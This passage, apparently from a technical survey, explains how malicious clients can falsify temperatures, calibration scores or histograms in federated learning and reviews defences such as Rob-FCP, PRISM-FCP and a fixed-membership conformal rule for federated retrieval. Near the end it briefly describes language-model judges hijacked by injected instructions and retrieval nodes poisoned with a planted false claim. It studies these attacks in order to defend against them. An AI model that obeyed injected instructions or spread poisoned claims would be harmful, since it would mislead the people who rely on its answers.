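The damage also depends on whether the server averages T or 1/T. In FedTemp, as Maddock and colleagues write it, clients send 1/T, the factor that multiplies the logits. A false report of T = 20 then raises the resulting temperature only to 1.47, but a false report of T = 0.1 lowers it to 0.85, which raises the confidence to 0.71. The main risk therefore shifts from under-confidence to over-confidence when the server averages 1/T instead of T.

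Bin counts are just as easy to falsify. If a bin holds 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions, its corrected confidence is 0.6. A client that invents 100 correct predictions raises this to 0.8.

Maddock and colleagues clip each client's contribution to protect privacy, which also reduces the damage a malicious client can do. If a client can move T by at most 0.5 from its current value of 1.4, the mean rises only to 1.425. If a client can add at most ten correct predictions to the bin, the confidence rises only to 0.64, but ten malicious clients could still add 100 in total.

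A limit that suits honest data can be too high for security. On CIFAR-10, Maddock and colleagues set the limit at 10 for examples that belong to a class and 50 for those that don't, which are far more common. In a bin with 60 cats and 40 other animals, one client could raise the share of cats from 0.60 to 0.64 or lower it to 0.40.

Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own messages, and a malicious client could skip this step. Enforcing the clipping limit would require each client to prove that its hidden message is within the limit. ACORN, a 2023 protocol, adds this kind of input validation to secure aggregation.

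The median has a different weakness. When honest clients fit very different values of T, the median can be wrong even without an attack, and a few false reports can change it greatly. Suppose the earlier two-class model, which has a confidence of 95.3% on every photo, is right on 95% of the photos at 11 clients, which fit T = 1.02, and on 60% at nine others, which fit T = 7.4. The median is 1.02, so the confidence stays at about 95%, but the model is right on only 79% of all the photos. The correct T is about 2.2. If two of the 11 clients falsely report a very high T, the median rises to 7.4 and the confidence drops to 60%.

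Ordinary secure aggregation also prevents the server from computing a median, because the server sees only the sum of the temperatures. One workaround is to divide the possible temperatures into intervals and have each client send a list with a 1 for the interval that contains its T and 0 for every other interval. The sum of these lists is a histogram, from which the server can estimate the median. But a malicious client could enter 1,000 instead of 1, so the protocol would also need proof that each list contains exactly one 1 and that every other entry is 0.

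### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. It requires labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Each example gets a score, usually one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class, so a high score means a poor prediction. With n examples, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where

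k = 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up

With 99 examples, k is 90. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the cutoff. In the cat example, the scores are 0.33 for "cat", 0.76 for "dog" and 0.91 for "fox". If the cutoff is 0.80, the set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the 99 calibration examples and the new one come from the same distribution, the score of the new example's true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the cutoff and the true class is in the set.

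This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. Changing the training temperature distorts the scores of the calibration examples and of new inputs in the same way, and the cutoff adjusts. In the idealised two-class calculation from the theory section, the manipulation changes the size of the logits but not their order, so the ranking of the scores and every set are the same as with an honest model. With more classes the ranking can change, so the sets may become larger, but they still contain the true label 90% of the time.

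The cutoff will be wrong if the calibration data are easier than the users' inputs, or if somebody falsifies the scores.

Conformal prediction also doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, so if easy and hard photos are equally common, the sets could contain the true label for every easy photo but only 80% of the hard ones. The model's confidence of 0.67 doesn't change, and the set {cat, dog} doesn't show how much more likely "cat" is. A heart monitor that forwards low-confidence readings would need a new rule, such as forwarding every reading whose set contains more than one label. A poor model can also reach 90% coverage, but only with sets so large they are of little use.

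### How false scores move the cutoff

In federated conformal prediction, each client computes scores on its own labelled examples, and the server estimates the cutoff for the pooled scores from compressed summaries that the clients send. If all clients are honest and new inputs come from them roughly in proportion to their data, the coverage guarantee holds, apart from a small error due to compression.

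False scores can move the cutoff in either direction. Suppose that a share a of the pooled scores is false. If all of these are zero, the cutoff is too low, and coverage falls to

(0.9 − a) / (1 − a)

With a 90% coverage target, if a fraction a of the scores are false and all fall below the cutoff, the prediction sets contain the true label 87.5% of the time for a = 0.2 and 83.3% for a = 0.4. If the false scores are all one, the highest possible value, and make up more than 10% of the total, the cutoff rises to one. Every set then contains all the labels, so it always includes the true one but gives no information about which it is.

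### Rob-FCP

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, proposed Rob-FCP, which removes suspicious clients before it computes the cutoff:

1. Each client sorts its scores into H bins and sends the server the share in each bin.
2. The server computes the distance between every pair of these histograms.
3. It gives each client a suspicion score, which is the average distance to its h − 1 nearest neighbours, where h is the number of honest clients.
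4. It keeps the h clients with the lowest suspicion scores and computes the cutoff from their histograms.

To avoid exclusion, a malicious client has to keep its report close to the honest ones, which limits its effect. In a simplified example, each client reports only the share of its scores below 0.5. Three honest clients report 70%, 75% and 80%, and a malicious one reports 100%. Their suspicion scores are 7.5, 5, 7.5 and 22.5, so the server drops the malicious client. If that client reports 85% instead, its suspicion score is 7.5, the same as the score of the honest client that reports 70%. The server might then drop the honest client, but this would raise the average share only from 75% to 80%.

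The server needs the number of honest clients, h, or an estimate of it. Kang and colleagues estimate h by first assuming that about half of the clients are honest, then searching for the number at which the retained histograms fit a normal distribution well and the rest fit it badly.

They also prove a bound on coverage. If most clients are honest, the following holds with high probability:

|coverage − 90%| ≤ S + (N / n) · D / (1 − r) + compression error

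Here n is the smallest number of calibration examples on any honest client, N is the total number on the malicious clients, and r is the ratio of malicious to honest clients. D measures heterogeneity as the largest difference between two honest clients' expected histograms, summed over the bins. S is a sampling term that shrinks as n grows.

The bound guarantees little when clients' data are heterogeneous. If every client has the same amount of data, N/n is the number of malicious clients. With one malicious client among 20 and D = 0.05, the heterogeneity term allows an error of about 5 percentage points. With 40 malicious clients among 100, the term is 120 times D, so the same D would allow an error of 600 points, which is no restriction. Kang and colleagues note that the bound approaches the target as honest clients get more data, but the heterogeneity term shrinks only if the malicious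 clients' data do not grow in proportion.

The sampling term, S, is also large. With ten bins, 10,000 calibration examples per client and one malicious client among 20, S alone is about 57 points at 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues report that their bounds were tight on Tiny ImageNet, but the formula doesn't seem to give tight bounds for a dataset of only 120,000 images. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Rob-FCP than the bound is.

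In the main experiments, 40% of the clients were malicious and the data had moderate label skew. The table shows coverage and the average number of labels per set, out of 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | False scores | Coverage without filter (%) | Labels per set | Coverage with Rob-FCP (%) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 89.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
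| CIFAR-10 | Lower the cutoff | 82.9 | 1.8 | 89.7 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raise the cutoff | 100 | 10 | 89.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise added | 97.0 | 3.9 | 92.1 | 2.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 89.9 | 42.4 | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Lower the cutoff | 82.5 | 27.8 | 90.3 | 43.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Raise the cutoff | 100 | 200 | 90.4 | 43.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random noise added | 94.2 | 61.5 | 92.8 | 54.9 |

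The unfiltered results are close to the 83.3% and 100% calculated above. Rob-FCP nearly eliminated the effect of the extreme scores, which are easy to detect. It was less successful against random noise, which leaves a malicious client's histogram closer to an honest client's. On Tiny ImageNet, the sets still contained about 12 more labels than without an attack.

Heterogeneity between clients reduced coverage less than the bound allows. With strong label skew and false scores that lowered the cutoff, Rob-FCP kept coverage between 89.5% and 91.3% on four datasets. Kang and colleagues attribute the small effect of heterogeneity to the use of a finished model, whose scores differ less between clients than training updates do. In another test, malicious clients copied an honest client's histogram, which barely changed coverage even without the filter.

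The number of bins and the server's estimate of how many clients are malicious matter more. With 40% of clients adding noise on Tiny ImageNet, coverage was between 88.8% and 90.7% with 10 to 1,000 bins, but only 71.8% with two bins and 80.3% with 10,000. Too few bins hide the differences between clients, and too many leave most bins nearly empty. A wrong estimate also lowered coverage, to 86.8% when the server assumed 5% of clients were malicious and 88.0% when it assumed 45%. The best result came when it assumed 25%. (The paper gives the true share in this test as both 40% and 25%.) If the estimate is too high, the server drops honest clients with unusual data, as MultiKrum can.

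The same filter could in principle protect the bin counts used for recalibration, since it only compares histograms, but nobody seems to have tested this. The server has to see each client's histogram, so the filter does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Sharing only part of the model

Rob-FCP assumes that training was secure. Two papers from 2026 add some protection during training by having clients exchange only a random part of the model in each round. If a malicious client adds random noise to its update, only the noise in the shared part reaches the server. Sharing M of the model's D parameters reduces the expected squared size of this noise to M/D of what it would be if all parameters were shared.

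In both papers, the models predict numbers instead of classes. The score is the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the output is an interval that extends by the cutoff on either side of the prediction. A lower training error generally gives narrower intervals.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Clients exchanged 15 of the model's 50 parameters per round. The attackers added noise during training and falsified their scores during calibration. The paper's method, PRISM-FCP, filtered clients by their histograms and reached 90.0% coverage with an average interval width of 1.76. Rob-FCP also reached the target coverage, but its intervals were wider, at 2.04. Without a filter, coverage fell to 87.5% when the false scores were zero, matching the formula's prediction for a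 = 0.2. When the false scores were very high, coverage rose to 100% and the width to 7.77.

PRISM-FCP's intervals were therefore about 14% narrower than Rob-FCP's. The shorter conference paper from May, *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), reports a much larger gain. In its experiment, Rob-FCP's intervals were 1.8 times as wide as PRISM-FCP's, with the same numbers of clients, attackers and shared parameters. Malicious clients added noise in 25% of rounds instead of 20%, and the simulated data differed slightly, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

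The gains were similar or smaller on real data. When predicting the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, sharing a quarter of the parameters reduced the average interval width from 74.3 to 64.1 kelvins. For a neural network with about 211,000 parameters that predicted the release years of songs, sharing 30% of them narrowed the intervals only from 28.9 to 27.6 years, and the standard deviation across the five runs was about four years.

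Robust aggregation helped far more than partial sharing. Under the same kind of noise attack, when the server took the median of each parameter across clients instead of the mean, intervals were 0.44 wide, compared with 1.62 for PRISM-FCP and 2.04 for Rob-FCP. Combining the median with partial sharing gave intervals 0.50 wide. Partial sharing is therefore mainly useful for reducing communication, by 80% in this test.

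All of these methods reached 90% coverage once the server removed the false scores, although some of the models were much worse than others. This agrees with the ranking argument. Damage during training made the intervals wider but did not make them miss the true value more often.

Partial sharing would probably not stop a temperature manipulation, though neither paper tests classifiers. The theory assumes random noise that averages to zero, but a client with an unusual τ pushes the logits in a consistent direction. Partial sharing weakens honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so the logit at which they balance should stay the same.

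### Protection when clients also answer queries

Rob-FCP and PRISM-FCP protect the cutoff but not the scores of new inputs. This matters when several nodes score each input together, as in federated retrieval, where each node searches its own documents and scores the possible answers to a question, and a central hub averages the scores. A malicious node can lower the cutoff by reporting low scores during calibration, then push the correct answer out of the prediction set by reporting high scores for it later.

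*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (September 2026) handles malicious nodes without identifying them. The hub has all nodes score the same labelled questions and assumes that at most A of them are malicious. Any group that leaves out at most A nodes could therefore be the honest group. The hub computes a cutoff for each possible group and keeps an answer if its average score in at least one group is at or below that group's cutoff.

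The paper illustrates the rule with a question about which dry material conducts electricity. At most two of the 16 nodes are malicious. Fourteen nodes report 0 on every calibration question, and they report 0 for copper and 0.1 for wood. The other two report 0.8 on every calibration question and 0.9 for every answer. If the hub could use one group for the cutoff and another for the answer, the highest cutoff would be 0.114 and the lowest average for wood would be 0.1, so wood would stay in the set. But within any one group, the average for wood is 0.1 above that group's cutoff, so the hub drops wood and returns only copper.

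The guarantee has no heterogeneity term. The true honest group is always among the possible groups, so the set contains every answer that the honest nodes would have kept. Coverage is therefore at least 90% by the ranking argument, whatever the malicious nodes report. If nodes fail at random, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the probability that more than A of them fail.

In the experiments, two of the 16 nodes were malicious. The table shows set sizes when these two always reported the highest score, and coverage when they reported low scores during calibration and high ones afterwards. Most questions have four possible answers. OpenBookQA contains school science questions, and MedQA-US contains medical exam questions.

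| Language model | Questions | Answers per set, honest nodes only | Answers per set, new rule | Coverage, plain average (%) | Coverage, new rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenBookQA | 3.53 | 3.65 | 54.6 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenBookQA | 1.72 | 1.87 | 82.1 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OpenBookQA | 1.12 | 1.18 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MedQA-US | 2.18 | 2.31 | 76.9 | 89.9 |

The new rule kept coverage at about 90% and added less than 0.2 answers per set. The GPT-2 results again show that coverage alone is a poor measure of usefulness, because that model reached the target by keeping nearly every answer. In simulations, raising A from two to six added about a fifth of an answer per set, so a cautious limit makes the sets only slightly larger.

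Removing suspicious nodes was less safe. When some Llama judges were hijacked by injected instructions, dropping the two judges with the most errors gave smaller sets, but in two thirds of the runs it also removed answers that the honest judges supported. Rob-FCP also excludes clients, but by a different criterion.

The formal guarantee excludes poisoned models, but the ranking argument still holds if the damage happens before calibration and does not change afterwards. In one test, a false claim in a node's documents made that node choose the planted wrong answer to 75–94% of the OpenBookQA questions. Coverage still held because the claim was present both during and after calibration. It should also hold for a global model that has already been manipulated, provided that training stops before calibration and does not depend on the calibration examples.

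The number of possible groups the hub has to check rises from 137 with 16 nodes and A = 2 to 43,745 with 64 nodes and A = 3. If different nodes are malicious for different questions, the method's coverage can fall below the target, although a simpler rule with larger sets keeps its guarantee. The method also requires the hub to have its own labelled questions.

Comparing groups of clients that could all be honest might still help a server that has to rely on clients' temperatures. In the opening example, if at most one of the 20 clients is malicious, the server can average T over every group of at least 19. The honest clients' average must lie within the range of results, 1.4 to 2.38, so the confidence in the cat photo must be between 0.48 and 0.58. The server would get a range instead of a single corrected confidence, and it would need to see each client's temperature. Nobody appears to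 have tested the idea.
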